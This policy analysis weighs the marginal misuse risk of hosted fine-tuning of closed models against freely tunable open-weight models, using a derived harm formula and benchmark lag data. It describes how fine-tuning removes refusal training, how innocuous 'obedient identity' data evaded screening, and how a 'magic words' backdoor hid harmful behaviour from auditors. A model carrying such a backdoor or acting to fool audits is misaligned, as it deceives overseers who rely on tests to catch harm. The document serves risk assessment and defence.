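# Marginal risk of fine-tuning closed AI models when open-weight models can be freely tuned

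## Hosted fine-tuning, open weights and the dispute over restriction

Fine-tuning trains a finished AI model further on new examples or rewards, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Companies use it to fit a general language model to a narrower job, such as classifying documents or answering in a fixed format. Several large developers have sold hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies the training material and the developer trains the model on its own servers. The customer can use the resulting model but never holds the weights. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can retrain the model without asking permission. Hosted fine-tuning worries safety researchers because customers can use it to train away a model's refusals to help with harmful requests. But open-weight models a few months behind the frontier are free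 to download and retrain, so it is unclear how much harm a developer prevents by withholding the service.

### Weights and how training changes them

A language model's weights are the many numerical parameters it uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that reported on open-weight models in 2024, describes them as values that a model has learned from numerous examples. The weights of a closed model stay with its developer, and outsiders reach it only through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send inputs and receive outputs. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run and modify. Hadley (2026) writes in a counter-terrorism journal that the two differ in control, because the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who is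 using it for what, while nobody can recall a published file.

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer provides prompts together with the answers that the model should give. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change to them. Each of the $m$ examples consists of a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions to the model), a user's message $u_i$ and a wanted answer $a_i$. Training looks for the change in weights that makes the wanted answers most probable. Nothing in the formula depends on whether an answer is a careful translation or working malware, which is why one and the same service can suit a translator and an attacker.

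In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader, a program that scores each answer, instead of example answers. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the platform samples several answers to each prompt, runs the grader on them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the model never gets a task right, the grader has nothing to reward, so this kind of training won't help.

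### A hosted job, step by step

*Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's companion guide, describes how a customer prepares a file of example conversations (at least ten, with fifty recommended to start), uploads it, picks a base model and starts the job. The provider screens the file before training. In OpenAI's reinforcement service, an automated check runs when the job starts. Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning through its Azure cloud, checks the data on import. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message listing the kinds of harm.

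If the file passes, the provider trains the model and then tests it. OpenAI tests each tuned model in thirteen categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm, sexual content and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many answers fail. No category is devoted to weapons or hacking, though the illicit category presumably covers much of both. The tests check what the model will produce, but not whether training has made it more skilled.

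Once a model passes, the customer can call it by its own identifier through the same API as any other model, so every query still runs on the provider's machines.

Providers have let customers fine-tune only some of their models. *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, lists what was available in late 2025. Anthropic offered only the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud. OpenAI offered its GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini but not GPT-5, and Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro, its flagship at the time. OpenAI will accept no new self-serve fine-tuning jobs after January 6, 2027, whereas Microsoft (2026) was still extending its service in April.

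Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model runs the same optimisation on their own or rented computers, and no provider reads the training file, tests the result or logs its use. The NTIA points out that such customisation takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, and that removing the weights from a distribution site does little once people have copies they can share by other means. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that a host can roll out a fix to all its users at once, while a corrected open-weight model offers protection only where downstream developers adopt it.

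### Refusal training and external safeguards

Developers protect a model in two places, and fine-tuning reaches only one of them.

Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning that a developer does before release to teach a model to decline harmful requests. Because it works by changing the weights, later training can undo it. Other safeguards operate outside the weights, such as classifiers that filter inputs and outputs, account checks, monitoring for misuse, and bans. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, lists similar measures that a provider can take when people use a model through its API, and adds that someone who has downloaded the weights can generally remove these protections easily. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring among the safeguards the company itself applies.

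A person with an open-weight model can remove its refusals and choose not to run any external safeguards. A customer of hosted fine-tuning can also try to remove the refusals, but cannot switch off the provider's classifiers or stop the provider from closing the account. The value of these remaining safeguards depends on how well they work and whether the provider applies them to tuned models as carefully as to its own.

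### The 2023 experiments and the Stanford brief

In 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. Qi and colleagues used that service to try to make the model stop refusing harmful requests, and also tried this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven kinds of use that the two companies' policies forbid, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. The rate before fine-tuning varies slightly in the table because different training sets used different system prompts.

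| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, hosted | Llama-2-7b-Chat, open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient identity" examples (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction set | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, an ordinary instruction set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

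The ten-example attack on the closed model cost less than $0.20. OpenAI's screening of training data flagged none of the hundred harmful examples, but GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all of them, so better screening was possible. The identity examples are harder to screen out because they contained no harmful content. They trained the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent and to begin its answers to harmless requests with an eager phrase, and none of the filters the researchers tried, including GPT-4, flagged them.

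Qi and colleagues also tried some defences. Mixing a hundred safe examples into the hundred harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still far higher than before tuning. They suggested testing each tuned model before release, as OpenAI's guide now describes, and then showed one way to evade such tests. They trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless three "magic words" followed. It answered harmfully 4.2% of the time on plain prompts, so an auditor would have seen almost no change, but 63.3% of the time when the words were added.

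Later evidence is most mixed on the finding that fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens a model's refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tuned two small open-weight models on Alpaca and Dolly, five times for each pairing of model and dataset. Harmful compliance rose substantially in every case, though the size of the rise varied even when only the random seed changed. The rise was much smaller when they trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that unfamiliar content in the data was more to blame than the mechanics of training. In a smaller trial on OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o-mini, they found no such rise, and the job log showed a safety check. This was only one model, and outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI did during training, but the result suggests that a host could fix the accidental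 loss of refusals.

Several of the same researchers presented the 2023 results to policymakers in a Stanford policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024). The brief concluded that closed models which customers can tune are "much closer to open-access models in risk profile" than the debate about open versus closed models had allowed for, and it advised policymakers to concentrate on how people use models downstream. It is slightly inconsistent about how close the two are, elsewhere calling their risk profiles similar and in one passage referring to the same risks. The experiments support only the milder wording. They show that fine-tuning undermines refusal training in both kinds of model, but an attacker who tunes GPT-3.5 Turbo does not get a copy of the model, and OpenAI could still withdraw access. Henderson and colleagues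 also acknowledge that closed models may prove better suited to future defences, with some loss of privacy for customers.

Cost is a less reliable way to distinguish hosted fine-tuning from open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) acknowledges that customers have also removed safety training through a fine-tuning API, but calls removal "far cheaper and irreversible" when the weights are public. Removal is indeed irreversible in that case, but the paper also cites an attack on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that took just under $200 of computing, about a thousand times what Qi and colleagues paid OpenAI. The comparison is inconclusive because the models differ in size and an attacker using a hosted service today must get past stricter checks. Still, it doesn't support the claim that the open route was cheaper.

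### Three views of withholding

One view is that a developer should not let customers tune its strongest models. Henderson and colleagues found that tuning mostly uncovers what a model could already do. If so, removing a model's refusals does more damage the more capable the model is. An attacker who cannot tune the best closed model must either use it with its refusals intact or turn to a weaker open-weight model. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) comes closest to this position, though it does not call for withholding fine-tuning. In its experiments, several major providers' tunable models reached almost the maximum harmfulness score after tuning. It concludes that companies should weigh the significant risks of offering fine-tuning for ever more powerful models against the benefits.

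This view holds only if the developer's lead is worth protecting. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lead at about six months and argues that this gives people time to learn of a danger and prepare before open-weight models pose it too. That argument concerns AI takeover, however, and the post describes human misuse, such as hacking and bioterrorism, as more troubling. The argument applies to fine-tuning only if a service that tunes frontier models would shorten that time.

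Others may reply that withholding achieves little because open alternatives are so close. Hugging Face, whose business is distributing open models, supports this premise. In its *2024 NTIA Response* (2024), it told the US government that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. This is weak support, because a developer deciding today cares about the months before the equivalent arrives.

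Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, comes closest to a full argument, though he writes about restricting open weights, not hosted tuning. He holds that restriction without supervised alternatives pushes demand towards offshore providers and informal channels, where nobody can audit it. His evidence comes from chip smuggling under export controls and from employees who use AI tools their firms have banned, so it shows that people evade restrictions but not how many would-be tuners do. His remedy is monitored cloud environments, which he expects to keep a larger share of activity where it can be audited. Hosted fine-tuning is, or could be, such an environment, so his remedy gives a reason to care whether people tune there or on open weights.

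The case for hosting is that a provider that runs the fine-tuning job can see misuse and stop it. MIRI (2024), a research institute known for its alarm about advanced AI, told the NTIA that monitoring queries, outputs and any fine-tuning can reduce the risks of current and near-future models. The Institute for Advanced Study's *AIPGWG Mar 2024 Recommendations to NTIA on Open Models* (2024), by a working group on AI policy, mentions tuning a proprietary model in a controlled setting as a middle option between fully open and fully closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes another use for hosting. A developer that plans to publish its weights can first let people tune the model on its servers, with few limits on the data, and watch what they try.

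In the best-known example of such control, OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using its models through ordinary access rather than fine-tuning. OpenAI argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware. More recently, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an AI agent that inspects a customer's training data and the tuned model, and showed that it can detect harmful fine-tuning before the model goes into service. However, Qi and colleagues designed both the obedient-identity examples and the magic words to look innocent to an inspector.

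Detection is also limited, however good the auditing, because an attacker whom the host catches and bans can download an open-weight model the same day. The attacker then loses whatever the closed model could do that the open one cannot, and has to set up the training again.

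## How to calculate the marginal risk of hosted fine-tuning

The marginal risk of hosted fine-tuning is the expected harm if a developer offers the service minus the expected harm if it doesn't. A developer deciding whether to offer it has to estimate both, because attackers who are refused or banned can turn to open-weight models. Researchers developed this kind of comparison for decisions about publishing model weights, and it needs some adapting for hosted fine-tuning.

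### A measure built for open release

Regulators of older industries have long reasoned this way. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) mentions a principle of European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

The idea of marginal risk became prominent in AI policy in late 2023. AI Snake Oil's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* recounts that the White House had told the NTIA to consult the public on open models and had taken no position itself. A Stanford brief from the same weeks, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), said the critical question was the marginal risk of open models compared with closed models or older technologies. It found little evidence on that risk.

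Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, then turned the question into a procedure, which they based on threat modelling in computer security. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

1. identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model;
2. establish how much risk exists without open models;
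3. establish what defences exist already;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences;
5. ask how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two threats. For finding software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of the open models of early 2024 to be low, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no case in which open models had helped attackers. For sexualised images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but people could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share the result with non-experts. This added risk therefore came largely from fine-tuning. The researchers also checked seven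 earlier studies of misuse against the framework's six steps and found the risk analysis incomplete in six of the studies.

The NTIA adopted the approach in its 2024 report, with general agreement from commenters. It counted a risk as marginal only if powerful models with public weights pose more of it than similar models without public weights, less powerful AI models, and other technologies such as search engines. The risk must also come from future releases and go beyond what is posed by weights already in circulation. The agency warned that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence for a restriction may arrive only after the release that the restriction would have stopped. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the NTIA found that the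 evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act as capabilities grew.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) later adopted the concept in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main international synthesis of the science. They describe marginal risk as the extent to which publishing a model "counterfactually increases societal risk beyond that already posed by existing models" or by other technologies. They call it one approach to evaluating open releases, but a hard one to apply because a model's effect on harm depends so much on context. They also caution that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can substantially increase total risk.

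The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, compares open-weight models with the closed frontier to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. Weights that would exceed the frontier need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while weights well below it need only lighter checks. According to the framework, most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

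### Turning the comparison round

All of this work is about the risk that open release adds when the baseline is closed models. A developer deciding whether to host fine-tuning needs to know how much risk a tunable closed model adds when open weights are already available.

Existing definitions of marginal risk can be applied to hosted fine-tuning. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues apply the term to the "deployment or release" of a model, which can include a hosted service, and they list fine-tuning through an API as one of the levels of access to a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues allow for baselines other than the status quo, and they cite the 2023 attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo as a reason not to assume that closed release is intrinsically safer. Gomes uses the same attacks to argue that restricting open weights blocks only one route to a maliciously tuned model. His argument applies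 equally well to withholding hosted fine-tuning.

Publishing a model's weights adds risk mainly by freeing users from oversight, often at a level of capability that closed models have already reached. Hosted fine-tuning poses a different risk when compared with tuning open-weight models. The provider still oversees use, but attackers may get a more capable model than they could tune on their own.

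The marginal risk of hosted fine-tuning can also be negative. A hosted service might reduce misuse if it attracts people who would otherwise have tuned an open-weight model unobserved, and if the host then permanently stops some of them. A published model can hardly reduce misuse, except by helping defenders, because it gives attackers another tool and nobody can monitor how they use it.

### Deriving the formula

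A simple formula can hold both effects. Take one kind of misuse and a fixed group of people who want to fine-tune a model for it, and define:

- $H_o$: the yearly harm if all of them use their best alternative to the hosted service, which is usually an open-weight model;
- $H_c$: the yearly harm if all of them use the tuned closed model;
- $s$: the share who try the hosted service;
- $q$: the share of those who succeed, meaning that they get a harmful model past the host's checks and finish using it;
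- $k$: the share of stopped attackers who are out of action altogether, because the police catch them or they give up.

Without the service, the harm is $H_o$. With it, a share $1-s$ never try it and do harm at the old rate. Among those who try, a share $q$ succeed and do harm at the rate $H_c$. The host stops the other $1-q$. Of these, a share $k$ do no further harm, and the rest fall back on their alternative. The total is

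$$(1-s)H_o + s\,[\,qH_c + (1-q)(1-k)H_o\,]$$

Subtracting $H_o$ and collecting terms gives the change in harm from offering the service:

$$\Delta H = s\,[\,q(H_c - H_o) - (1-q)\,k\,H_o\,]$$

The term $q(H_c - H_o)$ is the harm added by attackers who get through and have a better model than they would otherwise have had. The term $(1-q)\,k\,H_o$ is the harm avoided because some attackers who try the host are blocked by its defences and give up. Withholding the service removes both effects, so it changes harm by the same quantity with the sign reversed.

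### A worked example

In this invented example, half of the attackers try the hosted service ($s = 0.5$), a fifth of those succeed ($q = 0.2$), and a tenth of those the host stops are caught or give up ($k = 0.1$). Harm is measured in arbitrary units, with $H_o = 10$.

Of 100 attackers, 50 stay away from the service and 50 try it. Of the 50 who try it, 10 get through and the host stops 40. Of those 40, 4 drop out and 36 go back to an open-weight model. Each attacker with an open-weight model does 0.1 units of harm a year on average.

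| $H_c$ | Harm by the 50 who stay away | Harm by the 10 who get through | Harm by the 36 who fall back | Total | Change from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 9.6 | −0.4 |
| 14 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 60 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 14.6 | +4.6 |

When $H_c$ is 10, the tuned closed model is no more useful to an attacker than the open-weight one. The ten who get through do the same harm they would have done anyway, and the four who drop out do none. The service therefore reduces harm by 0.4, and withholding it would make things slightly worse.

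At 14, the two effects cancel because the ten successful attackers together do 0.4 more harm than before, which equals the harm the four dropouts would have done. The decision then makes no difference to misuse and would have to be based on other considerations.

At 60, the closed model is six times as harmful as the open one in attackers' hands. The four dropouts still reduce harm by only 0.4, while the ten who get through add 5.0, for a net increase of 4.6. Withholding the service now prevents nearly a third of the harm that would occur with it. The host stops four out of five attackers in every row, so a good detection rate does not by itself make the service safe to offer.

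Much depends on $k$. If every stopped attacker falls back on an open-weight model, $k$ is 0 and the formula shrinks to

$$\Delta H = s\,q\,(H_c - H_o)$$

The added harm cannot be negative as long as $H_c$ is at least $H_o$. Better screening lowers $q$, which only brings the added harm closer to zero. So even if the provider sees misuse and closes accounts, hosting makes the world safer only if some of the people it stops give up instead of turning to an open-weight model.

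The share $s$, by contrast, scales the result and never changes its sign. The expression in square brackets is also the extra harm an average attacker does by trying the service instead of going straight to the alternative. When it is negative, a well-informed attacker who cared only about doing harm would stay away. So hosting reduces misuse only if some attackers underrate the host's defences, or choose the service for its convenience despite them. This is plausible, since plenty of criminals are careless. But careful attackers are probably more dangerous on average, and the arithmetic treats the four dropouts as typical. If they were the least able of the hundred and would have done half the average harm, the saving would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. Strictly, $k$ should be the share of harm that the stopped attackers would have done, which may be well below their share of the headcount.

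### What goes into the two harm terms

$H_o$ and $H_c$ each bundle several quantities together. The closest published formula, which helps to take them apart, comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagine a developer that wants to show that its assistant adds little risk from novices, people with little expertise and less than $30,000, who attempt something like making a dangerous pathogen. They subtract the risk without the assistant from the risk with the safeguarded assistant in use, and calculate each risk as

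$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the expected number of attempts, $D$ is the expected damage from a successful attempt, $f_T(t)$ is the distribution of the time attackers spend, and $p(t)$ is the probability of success after time $t$. The assistant affects only $p(t)$.

Safeguards enter as lost time. If an attacker could put $Q$ requests per day to an unguarded assistant, then $r$ requests would take $r/Q$ days. Evading the safeguards takes a further $E(r)$ days, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success later:

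$$p_{\text{guarded}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{unguarded}}(r/Q)$$

Suppose an attacker needs ten days to make the requests and thirty to evade the safeguards. The attacker then has the same chance of success on day forty as an unguarded model would have given on day ten, and anyone who quits after a month never gets that far. Clymer and colleagues propose estimating $E(r)$ by paying a team of testers to get harmful requests answered. Testers who would have lost their accounts continue with a time penalty. A separate trial sets this penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks.

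The same integral can supply both harm terms, with one curve $p(t)$ for a tuned open-weight model and another for the tuned closed one. If attempts and damage per success stay the same, the invented values $H_c = 60$ and $H_o = 10$ mean that attackers succeed six times as often with the closed model. That is possible only if their chance of success with open-weight models is less than about 17%. If that chance is higher, a sixfold increase in harm would also require more attempts or more damage from each success.

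Clymer and colleagues' model has no counterpart to $s$ or $k$, because it assumes a fixed number of attempts and doesn't include the option of switching to a rival model after failing. But it does account for delay, which the simpler formula leaves out by assuming that an attacker who falls back on another model has lost nothing. A host that delays someone by two months has probably prevented some harm, even if the person then downloads an open-weight model.

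### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only deliberate misuse. Honest customers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, and Williams and colleagues point out that the risk of accidents, such as bad medical advice, is likely to grow with the number of people exposed. A full account would need a separate term for the difference in accident risk with and without hosted fine-tuning, since a business that cannot tune a closed model may tune an open-weight one and damage its refusals instead. Fraser and colleagues found no loss of refusals in a trial of ordinary hosted tuning on GPT-4o-mini, which hints that this term could favour hosting.

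The calculation also leaves out benefits. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their framework, which has no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risk and so is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. The NTIA tried to consider both by applying its three conditions to benefits as well as risks. For hosted fine-tuning, the benefit to count would be what customers gain over the best model they could tune elsewhere.

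The formula also doesn't specify which alternatives $H_o$ covers. An analyst who estimates it from open-weight models alone leaves out the untuned closed model, which an attacker might be able to jailbreak with prompts. If including jailbreaks raised $H_o$ from 10 to 14 in the last row of the example, the harm added by the service would fall from 4.6 to about 4.0. This correction doesn't apply equally to every attacker, because one who has lost an account for malicious fine-tuning may also have lost access to the untuned model.

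Attackers can also combine models. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which a company could weaken its safeguards to match a competitor's without increasing misuse, and these conditions apply well here. Attackers must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable, noting that moving from a closed model to an open one may be relatively difficult, and the third unlikely to hold. In the formula, ignorance of the alternatives lowers $H_o$, difficulty in switching raises $k$, and a useful combination raises $H_c$ above its value for the tuned closed model alone.

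The result holds for only one threat at one time. Fraud and pathogen design need separate calculations, because a service's marginal risk might be slightly negative for one and heavily positive for the other. The result can also change over time, since $H_o$ rises as open-weight models improve. $H_o$ includes the models that attackers can already get, so it is what *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a post-AI baseline, as opposed to one fixed before modern AI.

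### Which terms researchers have measured

None of this work includes a yearly figure for $H_o$ or $H_c$. Researchers have measured capability, which helps in estimating the chance of success but is little help in estimating the number of attempts or the damage.

For example, OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, with o3, one of its closed models. The tuning improved gpt-oss's performance, especially in biology, but on average it still performed below o3. This is evidence about how capable an attacker's alternative was in 2025. It is weaker evidence about $H_c$, because o3 represented the closed frontier, not a closed model that a customer had tuned for harm.

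Tuning an open-weight model is clearly an alternative to hosted fine-tuning for harmful uses. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models tuned for harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls it unclear how much counterfactual risk such models pose compared with closed ones.

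There are partial measurements of $q$. In 2023 OpenAI's screening let through all 100 of the harmful training examples that Qi and colleagues submitted, which shows that the first check was then very easy to pass. But an attacker must also get past any later checks on the tuned model and its use, and keep the account long enough to finish, so the share of training files that pass screening is at best an upper limit on $q$.

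The shares $s$ and $k$ are the least known. OpenAI's report on the state-linked hackers it cut off shows that a host can stop people, but does not include how often they gave up. Clymer and colleagues would fill most of the corresponding gaps in their formula by surveying experts, and they describe the result as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

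## How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

In late 2026 the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by about three months on general tests and roughly four to seven months on hacking tests. These lags help estimate $H_o$, the harm attackers can do with their alternatives to hosted fine-tuning, because they indicate how capable those alternatives are. But a lag in months is a poor guide to how much more one model can do than another.

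### Computing a lag in months

To compute a lag, an analyst takes an open-weight model's test score and looks back for the day a closed model first reached it. If $O(t)$ is the best open-weight score on day $t$ and $C(u)$ is the best closed score on day $u$, the lag on day $t$ is

$$L(t) = t - \min\{u : C(u) \ge O(t)\}$$

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag for major releases since May 2024, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps one scale over time. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, while the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1, also closed, had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

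A lag computed this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Raschka also gives the lag at release for several earlier models:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
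| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

There is no clear trend in these lags. The shortest, from 2026, is only a week shorter than Llama's in 2024. They also reflect the times when open developers were closest to closed ones, so an attacker choosing between models at another time will usually face a longer lag.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the lag by averaging it over every day in a period. From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

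Epoch AI's rule for when an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one is lenient. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. An open-weight model counted as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch AI had required a higher central estimate instead, the average lag would have been six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 was released in April 2026 with a score of 151.6 and an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so under the stricter rule of comparing central estimates, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released. However, its range also includes the scores of much newer closed models.

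Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their strongest models, as Raschka notes too. Unreleased models matter less for fine-tuning risk than for judging who leads in AI, because customers can't fine-tune them.

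### The lag on hacking tests

Most published estimates of the lag in a dangerous skill are for hacking, and they are longer than the estimates for general capabilities. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, measured the lag with a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. The best open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and by October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

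The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took its own measurements. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave them 70 short tasks, each calling for a particular skill such as exploiting a flaw in a website, reverse engineering a program or breaking cryptography. It sorted the tasks by the kind of person who could typically do them:

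- 18 for someone with a technical background but little security experience;
- 25 for someone with one to three years in security;
- 19 for someone with three to ten years;
- 8 for an expert with more than ten.

Each model had five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released about four months earlier. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the interval between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 at 4.3 months. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had chosen the 70 tasks from a set of 96 to compare the results with older ones. When it used all 96 with a much larger token limit, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

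AISI also tested the models on simulated networks, including The Last Ones, a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until stalling at step 11.

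AISI's overall estimate is four to seven months because GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the simulated networks. V4-Pro must have been more than seven months behind the frontier on The Last Ones, since it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking.

AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

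In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The lag in hacking therefore shrank while Epoch AI's figure for the general lag rose slightly.

### What the two kinds of model cost to run

The open-weight models in AISI's study were much cheaper than the closed models they matched. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices:

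| Closed model and open-weight model | A 100-million-token network run | Each task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

AISI rented the open-weight models from other companies, so the real cost of running them may differ from these prices.

An attacker can spend the savings on more attempts. One network run with Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 70 with V4-Pro. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. A model that succeeds in one run out of ten therefore has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in nine runs. Low prices can make up for poor reliability if failed attempts don't alert the victim, but not for a step that the model never completes.

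### Kimi K3 and the 44-point difference

A joint British and American evaluation in July 2026 found a much larger difference in cyberattack ability than the lags would suggest. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%.

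All three figures come from ExploitBench, a test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, and the test records how far it gets. Early stages include making the program crash, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the best closed models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

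On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best closed models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one run out of ten, but the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. Yet by Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out that same month.

CAISI and AISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The public versions have those safeguards on, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them. For hosted fine-tuning, the results are closest to what an attacker could do after both training away a model's refusals and getting past the host's classifiers. They overstate what an attacker gains from training away the refusals alone.

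### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

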